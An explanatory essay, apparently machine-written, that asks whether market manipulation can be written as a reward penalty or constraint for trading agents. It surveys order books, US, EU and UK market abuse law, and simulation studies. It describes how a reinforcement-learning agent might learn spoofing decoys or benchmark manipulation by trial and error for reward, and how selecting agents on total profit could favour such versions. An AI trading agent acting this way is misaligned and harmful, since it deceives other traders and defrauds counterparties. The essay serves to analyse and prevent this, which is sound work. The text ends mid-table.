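# Whether market manipulation can be written as a reward penalty or hard constraint for trading agents

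## Order books, learning agents, and how a rule enters training

Market manipulation is trading, or talking about a traded asset, in a way that gives other investors a false picture of supply, demand or price. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes it as wilful conduct meant to deceive investors by "controlling or artificially affecting the price of securities", as quoted in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021). The rules were developed around human traders. A trading agent is a program that chooses its own orders using a strategy learned in training, whereas older trading programs follow instructions that a programmer wrote.

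Training pushes a trading agent to increase a single number, usually profit less costs. Anyone who wants the agent to obey the law must therefore express the law in a form that training can use, such as a penalty subtracted from that number or a constraint the agent may not break. Whether a rule against manipulation can be written this way depends a good deal on how markets match orders and how agents learn.

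### The limit order book

Most exchanges let traders send limit orders at any time. Each order names a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If someone on the other side has already posted a compatible price, the two trade at once. If not, the order rests in the limit order book, the visible list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this, with prices in dollars:

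| Price | Shares wanted | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|
| 50.06 | | 6,000 |
| 50.04 | | 5,000 |
| 50.03 | | 4,000 |
| 50.02 | | 3,000 |
| 50.00 | 2,500 | |
| 49.99 | 4,000 | |
| 49.98 | 6,000 | |

The best bid, the highest price any buyer offers, is 50.00. The best ask, the lowest price any seller will take, is 50.02. Traders commonly treat the midpoint between them, here 50.01, as the current price. Depth is the number of shares waiting at or near a price. Here it is 3,000 shares at the best ask, or 12,000 including the next two cents.

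Suppose an agent is instructed to buy 10,000 shares. If it sends a single order for all of them, it trades at the prices of the resting orders: 3,000 shares at 50.02, 4,000 at 50.03 and 3,000 at 50.04. It pays 500,300 dollars, 200 more than the shares would have cost at the original midpoint. The best ask is now 50.04, and the purchase has raised the midpoint by a cent to 50.02. This change is called price impact. It is temporary if new sellers soon refill the lower prices and permanent if they do not.

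Prices can also move without any trade. If the seller at 50.02 cancels just before the agent's order arrives, the best ask rises to 50.03 and the same purchase costs 80 dollars more. Traders often cancel for ordinary reasons, such as news or a change in a related price.

Traders also read the book for hints of where the price is going, so a resting order acts as a signal. Wang and colleagues simulated a market in which some traders ignored the book and priced their orders from their own estimates of the share's value, while others used recent orders to estimate how likely an order at each price was to trade. In a range of settings without manipulation, learning from the book improved traders' results and made market prices track value more closely. When a manipulator entered, its fake orders misled the learners. Fewer traders then found it worthwhile to learn from the book, though some still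 did, and the total gains from trade fell.

### The forms of manipulation

Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. The agent with 10,000 shares to buy could post a decoy order to sell 20,000 shares at 50.03, just behind the best ask. Suppose traders who read the book see heavy selling and lower all their quotes by two cents. The agent then buys its shares for 500,100 dollars instead of 500,300 and withdraws the decoy. Wang and colleagues illustrate the practice with an alleged case that took 0.6 seconds. They also describe the best-known prosecution, in which the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao in 2015. Sarao allegedly used an algorithm to place orders worth about 200 million dollars and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling. Layering is spoofing with the false orders spread over several prices, which makes the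 book look deep as well as lopsided.

Wash trading is trading with oneself or an associate without any real change of ownership, which makes a market look busier than it is. Marking the close is trading near the end of a session to move the closing or settlement price. Benchmark manipulation is broader. The manipulator moves a published price, such as a closing average, because other contracts settle by it, and may willingly lose money on the trades that move it. In a pump and dump, someone buys an asset, talks up its price with false or exaggerated claims, and sells to the people who believed them.

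A pump and dump works mainly through statements, while the others work mainly through orders and trades. This matters for training because an agent built on a language model can post a rumour, but an agent that outputs only orders cannot. Spoofing is slightly harder to classify because the decoy works through what other traders infer from it, but it is still an order, and the exchange has a record of it.

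### How a trading agent learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The training program then returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns states into actions. For the purchase of 10,000 shares the state might hold the number of shares still to buy, the minutes left and the visible book. The available actions would be to buy now, to post an order at some price, to cancel one, or to wait. If the agent buys $q_t$ shares at step $t$ for an average price $p_t$, a natural reward is

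$$r_t = -q_t\,(p_t - 50.01),$$

i.e., minus whatever it paid above the midpoint at the start. The single large order scores −200. The designer must also deal with shares left unbought when time runs out, for instance by making the agent buy them at whatever price then prevails. Otherwise an agent that buys nothing scores a perfect zero.

The agent learns by trial and error how to do better than −200. It plays through a session, then the training program adds up the rewards and adjusts the policy toward actions that preceded high totals. This repeats, often many thousands of times. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, used two standard methods. A deep Q-network estimates how much total reward each action will lead to and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes chooses at random to keep exploring. REINFORCE adjusts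 the probabilities of the actions directly, making actions more likely if they led to better totals than expected.

What an agent can learn depends on how its training market responds to its actions. Aldridge and colleagues trained their agents on recorded hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, so the agents' trades did not affect prices. A decoy order would earn nothing there because recorded prices cannot react to it. A companion paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), uses the same reward in a market where the agents' trades do move prices. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) covers further work of this kind, including experiments by Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino in which prices respond to the agents' trades and the reward takes price impact into account. A decoy becomes profitable when the market includes traders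 who read the order book. An agent that tries actions at random may well discover the sequence of posting a large sell order, buying, and cancelling the sell order, and it can learn to repeat that sequence for the reward without any concept of deceit.

### Where a rule can enter

Suppose the agent has found the decoy. Buying everything at once scores −200 without it and 0 with it. A designer who wants to stop the agent from using the decoy can intervene at four points.

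One is the reward. The designer measures something, here a cancelled sell order, and subtracts a penalty each time it occurs. A penalty of 150 dollars changes nothing, since −150 is still better than −200. A penalty of 250 reverses the ranking. The size of the penalty thus acts as a price for the conduct, and the agent will pay it whenever the gain is larger. Aldridge and colleagues use a reward with a built-in penalty, although the penalty concerns crashes and has nothing to do with manipulation. It starts from the agent's gain after trading costs,

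$$g_t = R_{t+1}\,e_t - c\,|e_t - e_{t-1}|.$$

Here $e_t$ is the agent's exposure, which can be nothing, half or all of its capital, and $R_{t+1}$ is the asset's next return. The agent pays a cost $c$ in proportion to how much it changes its exposure. The reward is then

$$r_t = \frac{g_t}{\hat\sigma_t + \epsilon} - \lambda\,s_t\,e_t,$$

where $s_t$ is 1 in any hour that counts as a crash and 0 otherwise. Dividing by recent volatility $\hat\sigma_t$ makes gains in wild and calm periods comparable ($\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero). The last term is the penalty: in a crash the agent loses $\lambda$ times its exposure. Penalties can also overshoot. One type of agent in the experiment carried a further penalty on volatility, and on two of the three currencies the REINFORCE version settled on holding nothing at all. Aldridge and colleagues call this a degenerate solution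 under a strong volatility penalty. They ran each configuration once in this pilot, so the result establishes that such a collapse can happen and says little about how often.

The designer can instead leave the reward unchanged and cap the measured behavior, for example at an average of one cancelled sell order per session. Training then searches for the most profitable policy within that limit. An average limit still allows many cancellations in a single session, and a profit-seeking agent has reason to use them where a decoy order is most profitable.

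A ban restricts the agent's actions directly. If the software between the agent and the exchange blocks every sell order until the purchase is complete, the agent cannot place the decoy, but it also cannot make any lawful sale during that time. The effect also depends on whether the block is in place during training, when the agent can adapt its whole strategy to it, or added only afterwards, when it removes actions from a strategy the agent learned without it.

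Finally, the designer can change what the agent sees. Wang and colleagues tested this idea as a way to protect the victims of spoofing. In one version, the exchange hid the price levels nearest the best bid and ask from everyone, which made it harder for a spoofer to place a misleading order where others would notice it. In another, traders ignored the levels where decoys were likely to be. For the agent under training, the designer would withhold the order book so that the agent could not time its decoys by the state of the market. Used alone, this is probably the weakest of the four methods, because an agent that cannot see the book can still post a sell order, find its next purchase cheaper, and learn the habit from the reward.

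### Trading agents in late 2026

Financial firms now use AI agents widely but seldom let them trade. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents and 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, or expected to within the coming year. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding.

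JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. Banks do use language models to build bots that answer clients' requests for currency quotes, Parsons reported in *Next-gen FX* (2026). Traders doubt that agents will replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026).

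Retail brokers have moved faster. At the end of September 2026, the American broker Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). The customer picks a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, which can include running a strategy overnight. More than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts through an earlier, more technical version. By default the customer approves each order, but PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) notes that customers can switch approval off and that they bear any losses. Public, Coinbase and SoFi launched their own agent products between March and June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). In June, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives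 wrote to the SEC to ask how it would police such trading. Their concerns included market integrity as well as customer protection.

Unlike the agent buying 10,000 shares above, these retail agents get their skill from a language model's general training and the customer's instructions, and they may receive a rule as a written sentence instead of a term in a reward.

### What a reward can measure

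Roberts lists three guardrails for Robinhood's agents: a separate account, a limit on how much the agent can trade at a time, and an optional confirmation. A programmer can write each in a few lines because the broker's records contain everything it refers to. Profit can be calculated just as easily from the same records. Market abuse law, however, defines the forbidden conduct by its effect on the price, the appearance it creates for other traders, and often its purpose.

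Aldridge and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to build an agent that does manipulate. Their "manipulator" receives a bonus of $\kappa\,|e_t - e_{t-1}|$ for changing its exposure, and gives little weight to distant rewards. They describe it as a stylised proxy for wash trading and for front-running, which is trading ahead of an order one knows is coming. The bonus outweighs the trading cost in the formula above, and so makes trading worthwhile for its own sake, whenever $\kappa$ exceeds $c/(\hat\sigma_t+\epsilon)$. With a cost of 0.1% and hourly volatility of 1%, that threshold is about 0.1. The resulting agent trades a lot, but nothing in the formula identifies who is on the other side of a trade, which is what distinguishes a wash trade from a genuine one. The agent also has no resting orders to cancel, so it cannot spoof. If the bonus were turned into a penalty, it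 would fall on every busy trader, including market makers, whose business is to offer continuously both to buy and to sell.

The decoy poses the same problem in a harder form. The exchange's log would show a sell order for 20,000 shares at 50.03, a purchase of 10,000, and a cancellation. A dealer who posted a real order and cancelled it after fresh news could leave an identical log. The two cents the agent saved per share are a distortion only relative to a price that nobody observed, and the false impression was in other traders' minds. The agent's purpose is also hard to establish, because its policy is a set of numerical weights that training adjusted to increase the total reward.

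## What market abuse law forbids, and which parts a program can observe

The legal test for the decoy order depends on what the agent was buying and where. The United States has one statute for futures and swaps and another for shares. The European Union has a single regulation for both, and the United Kingdom kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU. A court could find the decoy unlawful under any of these laws, but they differ on whether they require intent and whether the price must actually have become artificial.

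### American futures and swaps

The Commodity Exchange Act makes it a crime to manipulate the price of a commodity, a futures contract or a swap, which is a contract whose payments depend on some price or rate. The Act never defines manipulation. Mills and Dildei, in *The Necessity of Price Artificiality in Manipulation and Attempted Manipulation Claims*, list the four elements that the courts and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator of these markets, have settled on:

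1. The accused had the ability to influence market prices.
2. An artificial price existed.
3. The accused caused it.
4. The accused specifically intended to cause it.

An artificial price is one that does not reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand. In *Indiana Farm Bureau* (1982), the CFTC described specific intent as acting with the "purpose or conscious object" of producing such a price. A federal court held in 2018 that wanting to move the price is not enough, ruling against the CFTC in a case over the trading firm DRW. Almost any order can move the price a little, so a looser standard would cover much ordinary trading.

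Prosecutors have to prove much less for attempted manipulation than for completed manipulation. *Manipulation Law Under the Commodity Exchange Act* (Marcus and Kneller, 2019) lists only two elements: manipulative intent and an overt act that furthers it. Any order can be the overt act, so the offence depends almost entirely on intent, the hardest element to observe.

Congress added another route to liability in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under that Act, the CFTC wrote Rule 180.1, which prohibits the intentional or reckless use of manipulative devices and schemes to defraud. The CFTC maintains that a violation does not require an artificial price. Mills and Dildei disagreed. They read the rule as still requiring an artificial price for manipulation, though not for other kinds of fraud, such as deceiving customers.

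A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, has since upheld a conviction without one in *United States v. Phillips* (2025). Neil Phillips ran a hedge fund that had paid about 2 million dollars for an option. The option would pay 20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any time before expiry. In the early hours of 26 December 2017, with American and European markets closed, Phillips told a banker to sell dollars until the rate broke through that level. Selling 725 million dollars pushed the rate from about 12.58 to 12.499 in less than an hour. Phillips then stopped, and the rate soon rebounded to 12.545. Even if he had sold every dollar at the worst rate of the night, the fund would have lost only about 2.7 million dollars on the rand at the rebounded rate, against a payout of 20 million.

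All of those trades were real. The prosecution argued that Phillips traded to deceive the option's counterparty into paying, and the jury convicted him without having to find that the exchange rate was artificial. Even a perfect measure of artificial prices would therefore not cover this offence.

Dodd-Frank also created three narrower offences, each with a different standard of intent. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the regulator applies them. One offence is violating bids or offers, which means buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. It requires no intent, and a program can check for it by comparing each trade with the best price in the book. The rule does not apply where the exchange's software automatically matches orders at the best price, so an agent trading there cannot commit the offence. Buying up through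 several price levels, like the single order for 10,000 shares, is not a violation either, because each trade takes the lowest offer still available.

Another offence is intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading in the closing period, when the exchange determines the settlement price. Recklessness here means conduct so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the trader was unaware of what they were doing. A large effect on the settlement price is not an offence in itself. The CFTC lists some marks of an orderly market, and a program could compute most of them as it trades: consecutive prices bear a sensible relation to each other, price changes track volume, and a derivative's price stays in line with that of its underlying asset. The CFTC also recommends that traders assess market conditions before placing an order. CME, which runs futures exchanges, objected that this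 was impractical when orders take milliseconds. Software can measure market conditions that quickly, but forecasting how one more order will change them is much harder.

The remaining offence is spoofing, which the statute defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". The CFTC states that this excludes reckless trading and cancellations made as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. A single order can be enough, and an order that partly trades before it is cancelled can still be a spoof, so no number or rate of cancellations separates spoofing from lawful trading. Industry groups asked the CFTC to require an intent to manipulate as well, but it refused because Congress had not put one in the statute. Prosecutors must therefore prove that the trader intended to cancel, but not that the trader intended to mislead anyone.

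### American shares

For shares, the main provisions are sections 9(a)(2) and 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 9(a)(2) prohibits a series of transactions that creates active trading in a security, or raises or lowers its price, for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell it. A program can observe the trading and the price change in market data, but not the purpose. Section 10(b) is broader and prohibits manipulative or deceptive devices that break the SEC's rules. The main such rule is Rule 10b-5, on which the CFTC modelled its Rule 180.1. The Supreme Court has held that section 10(b) covers only fraud.

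It is therefore hard to say whether a genuine open-market trade is manipulation when the trader risks real money and makes no false statement, and the decisions Marcus and Kneller quote differ. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, required the trader to have put inaccurate information into the market or created a false impression of supply and demand. In *SEC v. Masri* (2007), a New York district court held instead that an open-market trade can be manipulation if the trader intends to affect the price artificially and has no legitimate economic reason to trade. The SEC must then prove that the trade would not have happened without the manipulative intent. In *SEC v. Koch* (2015), the appeals court in Washington treated marking the close as manipulation because its whole purpose is to lift the price to an artificial level.

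Suppose an agent buys shares in the last minute of the day to raise the closing price. Under *Masri*, the dispute is about why it bought and whether it would have bought anyway, so a constraint based on that case would have to establish what the agent would otherwise have done. Under *Colkitt*, a court would first have to find that the purchases, though real, gave a false impression of demand. A constraint based on *Colkitt* would therefore have to measure what the trades conveyed to others.

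Recent commodities cases tend to accept that real trades can be manipulative. Phillips's conviction is one example. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the prosecution of Avraham Eisenberg is another. Eisenberg bought large amounts of a crypto token on three platforms, which raised the value of a position he held on a fourth. He borrowed against that position, sold the token, and borrowed again against an opposite position, taking more than $100 million in all. The judge found that he had manipulated the price, but vacated the manipulation convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York. Eisenberg had argued that the lending platform's code permitted everything he did. That argument helped him against a separate fraud charge, but it did not make his purchases on the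 other platforms lawful. A developer should therefore be careful about assuming that whatever an exchange's software accepts is permitted.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's rules are in *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation. Article 12, as consolidated in December 2024 (European Union, 2024), covers any trade, order or other behaviour that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or that secures, or is likely to secure, a price at "an abnormal or artificial level". Neither part of this definition mentions intent. To rely on the exception, the trader must show that the trade had legitimate reasons and conformed with a market practice that the authorities have accepted.

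The trader's state of mind matters under other parts of Article 12. Someone who spreads false information is liable if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. A separate branch covers trades that affect the price and use a fictitious device or another form of deception. The first branch is enough for the decoy if the order was likely to mislead. An authority would not have to prove that anyone planned the cancellation or that the two-cent fall in other traders' quotes took place.

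The words "likely to" suit a program better than most of the vocabulary of market abuse, because they concern a probability that someone can estimate before acting. A designer could write them as

$$\Pr(M \mid s, a) \le \theta,$$

where $M$ is the event that action $a$, taken in state $s$, misleads other traders or distorts the price. The regulation gives no value for $\theta$, however, and the designer would still need a definition of $M$ and a realistic model of how other traders respond.

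This part of the law has changed little. *EU MAR and UK MAR* (Tricot, Hutter and colleagues, 2026) discusses the amendments to the regulation that took effect on 5 June 2026 mainly as changes to what companies must disclose. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2026), adopted in April, repeats the core definition in unchanged wording but updates the official indicators of manipulation. It came into force on 5 August as Regulation 2026/788, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026).

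The indicators are the closest the regulation comes to a list of measurable quantities. They include trades that leave ownership unchanged, rapid reversals of position, orders that alter the best bid or offer and then disappear, and trading at the moment a reference price is calculated. Authorities must take them into account, but an indicator does not by itself establish manipulation. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) now allow authorities to assess the indicators over periods longer or shorter than a day or trading session, which the Commission considers particularly relevant to algorithmic trading. Authorities may also count pending orders towards a trader's position, and they may look at traders who have no large position but would gain or lose from a price change in another way, such as through the terms of a loan. A penalty that resets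 every evening, or counts only completed trades in one share, would miss much of this.

The main definition of market manipulation leaves out intent, but the Commission's new description of layering and spoofing, which illustrates that definition, still refers to orders "with no intention to be executed". The UK's Article 12 keeps essentially the same definition, but the Treasury now has the power to specify the indicators, so the EU's 2026 changes do not apply there automatically.

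### Which elements appear in the data

An exchange's order data record who sent each order, its price and size, and when it traded or was removed. The firm running the agent can add the firm's other positions and the agent's internal calculations. The table lists the main legal elements and what a program could measure for each using both sources.

| Legal element | When a program can read it | Measurable stand-in | Gap |
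|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to influence the price | At once, as an estimate | The agent's share of volume, and how much of the book its order would use up | Large lawful traders have the same ability |
| Artificial price | Only by comparison with a price that never existed | Actual price minus an estimate of the price without the agent | The estimate does not separate legitimate from illegitimate demand |
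| Causing the artificial price | Only by the same comparison | Price change after the agent's orders, beyond what is usual | Other traders may be reacting to the same news |
| Specific intent to cause it | Not at all | Gains on other positions when the price moves | Traders who hedge hold such positions too |
| Violating bids or offers | At once | Trade price against the best price in the book | Very small, but many exchanges make the offence impossible |
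| Reckless disregard for an orderly close | Market disorder at once, a price reversal afterwards, awareness not at all | Share of closing volume, and how far prices return later | A trader may lawfully have a large effect on the close |
| Intent to cancel before execution | The cancellation afterwards, the intent not at all | How often and how quickly the agent cancels | Market makers cancel constantly |
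| False or misleading signal | Only afterwards, and in part | Movement in other traders' quotes after an order that later disappears | Genuine orders move quotes too, and nobody records what other traders believed |
| Likely to mislead or distort | At once, as a forecast | Probability in a simulated market | The answer depends on how the designer simulates the other traders |
| Purpose of inducing others to trade | Not at all | Trades by others that follow the agent's | Others follow informed traders as well |
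| No change of ownership | Afterwards, when both sides of the trade are known | The same owner on both sides | Associates may use separate accounts |

Proving that a price was artificial is hard even for prosecutors with months to study the data. WilmerHale notes that it is hardest when the effect on the price is short-lived or obscured by other trading, and when the accused only traded and made no false statement. A decoy order that lasts less than a second has a brief effect that other trading obscures, and an agent that outputs only orders never makes a false statement. The problem is harder still in training, which requires a verdict on each of perhaps thousands of sessions.

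### Intent in a strategy nobody chose

The jury in Phillips's case saw written messages in which he told the banker that his aim was to trade through 12.50. Once the rate got there, he told the banker to stop and asked for proof that it had. His expert witness offered an innocent explanation for the trades, which was that the option would disappear if it paid out, so the fund might have been buying rand to keep its exposure to a rising currency. A prosecution expert testified that the trading did not fit that strategy, but the calls and chats were much harder to explain away than the trades.

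Suppose a trading agent held the same option and its reward included the payout. Through trial and error, it could learn to sell dollars on a quiet night, stop at 12.499 and collect the payout. Its trading record might match Phillips's, but there would be no messages. The developers' purpose, raising the fund's profit, would be lawful, and they might never have thought of this strategy. A court would probably not find a "conscious object" in the agent's numerical weights. Under a test of specific intent, both the developers and the agent might therefore fall outside the offence, even though the counterparty would have lost the same 20 million dollars.

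Recklessness fits this situation better, because it concerns what people knew or could hardly have failed to know. A firm that saw decoy orders in its test logs and deployed the agent anyway would have a weak defense under Rule 180.1 or the closing-period rule. The spoofing provision requires more than recklessness, but a firm that watches its agent place decoys for months and leaves it running may still struggle to argue that it never intended them.

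Intent to cancel looks like the easiest mental element to translate into a penalty or constraint, because it concerns the agent's own next moves. A developer can run the policy forward from the moment it places an order and estimate how likely it is to cancel. But a market maker also expects to cancel a quote if the price changes. Spoofing differs from market making in that the order is not a good-faith attempt to trade, and the probability of cancelling does not show whether it was.

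### Defining manipulation by conduct or harm

Some lawyers would give intent a smaller role. Fletcher, in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, examines trades that look lawful and argues that American regulators have relied on intent without explaining how such trades damage the market. Fletcher would keep intent but also require harm to the market's efficiency or integrity. Harm to efficiency is interference with the market's ability to price an asset accurately, and its warning signs are market domination, volatility and illiquidity. Harm to integrity is an unjust transfer of wealth, where a trader creates conditions that improperly reduce the other side's chances.

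A program can estimate all three warning signs from volumes, price changes and the depth of the book. At least two were present when Phillips traded, since he was selling hundreds of millions of dollars into a market he had described as having no liquidity. But "unjust" and "improperly" are no easier to compute than "artificial". Fletcher offers the warning signs as reasons to investigate further, and a penalty based on them would also fall on a fund that had to sell in a crisis.

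Mills and Dildei take a related position from the defence side, arguing that the first question in any charge of attempted manipulation is whether the conduct could materially threaten the market. They borrow a test from competition law, a "dangerous probability" of success. If a gas trader falsely tells other traders that a major Midwest pipeline has shut down, prices may well move, but the same statement from a student in a physics class in Southern California is harmless. The test is close to the European "likely to" standard, and a developer could estimate the probability in simulation, but Mills and Dildei would also require specific intent.

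Only the European definition and the rule on violating bids and offers do not require intent. The usual objection to leaving intent out is that it is sometimes the only difference between lawful and unlawful trading, a view the CFTC took in *Indiana Farm Bureau*. In its comments on the disruptive-trading rules, the Futures Industry Association said many legitimate practices are "objectively indistinguishable" from the prohibited ones unless the law considers intent. Its example was a trader who, to be sure of completing a hedge, posts a larger order than necessary and then cancels the rest.

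A currency case that WilmerHale discusses strengthens the objection. A bank had agreed to sell a client about 2.25 billion pounds at the 3 p.m. benchmark rate, and it bought 1.2 billion in the last six minutes before 3 p.m. The pound reached its highest price of the day at 3 p.m., so the client paid more. Yet the bank needed the pounds to fill the order, and dealers may lawfully buy in advance to protect themselves. An appeals court overturned the conviction of the bank's head of currency trading, mainly because the Supreme Court had rejected the legal theory behind it. The order data alone would not have shown whether the bank was protecting itself or raising the price its client paid.

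This objection matters more in court than in training. A court that ignores intent may punish an innocent person, but a developer who ignores it mostly gives up some lawful profit, and can decide how much. A market maker would give up more, because its ordinary business would trigger many of the stand-ins in the table. A broad rule about conduct may also miss some manipulation. Phillips's offence did not depend on cancelling orders or trading with himself, and the option that made his trades worthwhile would not appear in any record of the currency market.

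## Deciding which of the firm's positions count in the reward

A trading agent could have learned to sell dollars as Phillips did if its reward had included his currency option, but it would have had no reason to if it had been rewarded only for its currency trades. The designer therefore has to decide which of the firm's positions count toward the agent's profit before adding any penalty.

### An agent with holdings tied to a benchmark

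*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) studies this incentive in a simulated market. Eleven traders exchange a single security through a limit order book, one unit at a time, over 10,000 time steps. The security's underlying value fluctuates randomly and tends to return to 100,000. Each trader arrives at random times, on average about 50 times per session, and each time gets a noisy reading of the value, withdraws any old order and posts a new one. Ten of the traders are background traders, who have private reasons to buy or sell and ask for a random margin of up to 1,000 on each trade. No trader can be more than 10 units long or short.

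The benchmark $\beta$ is the volume-weighted average price, meaning the total money paid in the session divided by the number of units traded. Shearer and colleagues chose it because earlier theoretical work had found it fairly hard to bias. The eleventh trader, the manipulator, has holdings outside the market whose value depends on $\beta$, and it tries to maximise

$$V = V_{\text{market}} + \psi\,\beta.$$

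Here $V_{\text{market}}$ is its gain from trading and $\psi$ is the size of the outside holdings, either +40 or −40, which is four times the largest position it can take in the market.

The manipulator trades like everyone else, except that it shifts each order's price by a fixed offset in the direction that helps its holdings. It can choose an offset of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. With $\psi = 40$ and an offset of 2,500, it bids 2,500 more than it otherwise would, often more than it believes the security is worth. Shearer and colleagues ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they sampled and looked for equilibria, in which no trader could do better by switching strategies. They repeated this for three kinds of market, ranging from calm prices with poor information to volatile prices with good information. In every setting they found an equilibrium in which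 the manipulator chose 2,500.

The manipulator earned less from trading than it did in the same market without manipulation, but its gain on the benchmark contracts it held more than made up for this. The background traders also did better, because the manipulator traded with them at generous prices. The combined trading gains of all eleven traders fell, since the manipulator was in effect paying others to make trades they would not otherwise have wanted. The main losers were whoever held the other side of the benchmark contracts, and the simulation did not include them.

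A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the holdings. Suppose a session has $N$ trades and the manipulator raises the price of $n$ of them by $\delta$, at a cost to itself of $n\delta$. The average price rises by $n\delta/N$, so its net gain is

$$n\delta\left(\frac{\psi}{N} - 1\right).$$

This is positive whenever the holdings exceed the number of units traded, no matter how many of the trades are the manipulator's own. The calculation leaves out how other traders respond, so it is only a guide. But in real markets, the volume of contracts that settle on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades used to calculate it.

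The researchers wrote that manipulator's strategy by hand. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added manipulators that learned their strategies through reinforcement learning with neural networks. The paper reports the same pattern of lower gains in the market and a larger gain on the benchmark.

The background traders estimated the security's value from their own readings, so the manipulator did not need to deceive them. It moved the benchmark by trading at prices that went into the average. Its trading partners made money, so a penalty based on their losses would have failed, and they would have had no reason to complain to a regulator.

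### Leaving the holdings out

The obvious remedy is to set $\psi$ to zero in the reward. Moving the benchmark then costs the agent money and earns it nothing. The 2019 experiment supports this, since the manipulator's trading gains fell when it manipulated. The remedy also avoids most of the difficulties with legal language, because the designer need not define an artificial price or establish intent.

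It does not prevent manipulation that pays within a single market. The decoy sell order saved the agent 200 dollars on its 10,000 shares without any outside holdings. The agent's own shares can also give it an incentive to manipulate. In the simulation, each trader's final position was valued at the security's true underlying value, which no trader could influence. A real firm cannot observe that value and will probably use the closing price. An agent that ends the day with 10,000 shares then gains 100 dollars for every cent it adds to the close. The designer can instead value the shares at a later price, such as the next day's average, but the reward then arrives later and is noisier.

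The firm can also reintroduce the incentive when it chooses between agents. Suppose it trains several versions that differ only by chance. Version A spreads its purchases over the day at a cost of 200 dollars. Version B tends to buy in the last few minutes, which costs 260 dollars and raises the closing price by half a cent. The training reward favors A. But if the firm also holds contracts on a million shares that settle at the close, the higher price adds 5,000 dollars to its total profit. Managers who keep whichever version coincided with the highest total profit will tend to keep B. Repeating this selection has the same effect as training agents on the profit the firm excluded from the reward, but more slowly.

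In live trading this effect would be weak. If the closing price typically moves by 50 cents a day, the contracts gain or lose about 500,000 dollars a day for reasons unrelated to the agent, and B's advantage would take thousands of days to detect. But a simulator can replay the same day with each version, which makes the difference visible immediately. A firm that wants to keep the holdings out of the reward should therefore keep them out of its simulated comparisons too.

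A firm may gain from a high close on Monday and a low one on Tuesday, so a fixed habit of buying late would help on one day and hurt on the other. An agent can do better if it observes something correlated with the firm's holdings, such as recent orders from the derivatives desk or a sudden change in its own risk limit. Selection on total profit can then favor a version that pushes the price in whichever direction the firm needs. The developer can check for such a signal by training a separate model to predict from the agent's inputs whether the firm would gain from a higher price. If the model does better than chance, the inputs contain information about the holdings.

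Some agents need to know the firm's positions to do their job, such as an agent that hedges the firm's options, which is ordinary lawful trading. Its reward usually depends on the combined value of the options and the hedge. A complete hedge removes most of the incentive to manipulate the market, because the firm loses on one side what it gains on the other. The incentive comes from whatever part of the position remains unhedged.

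The firm can divide the task between a program that calculates how many shares the hedge requires and an agent that receives only that number and a reward for buying the shares cheaply. This works if the calculation follows a fixed formula. If the firm instead trains the first program on total profit, that program may learn to request large purchases just before the close, and the agent will carry them out even though it has no incentive of its own to move the price.

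### When the gain is in another market

A penalty calculated from one order book misses any gain made in options, in futures or on another exchange. The largest current dispute over trading in one market to profit in another concerns Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused four of the group's companies of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. The interim order is attached to the National Stock Exchange of India's circular *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

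Traders can buy options on the index. A call gains value when the index rises, and a put when it falls. On 17 January 2024, when a set of these options expired, options trading was equivalent to 353 times the value of trading in the index's 12 shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded shares in all three of the index's largest banks. Most options traders therefore relied on an index whose level was set by trading in a much smaller market.

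SEBI's account of that day, in billions of rupees, is as follows.

| | Bank shares and futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
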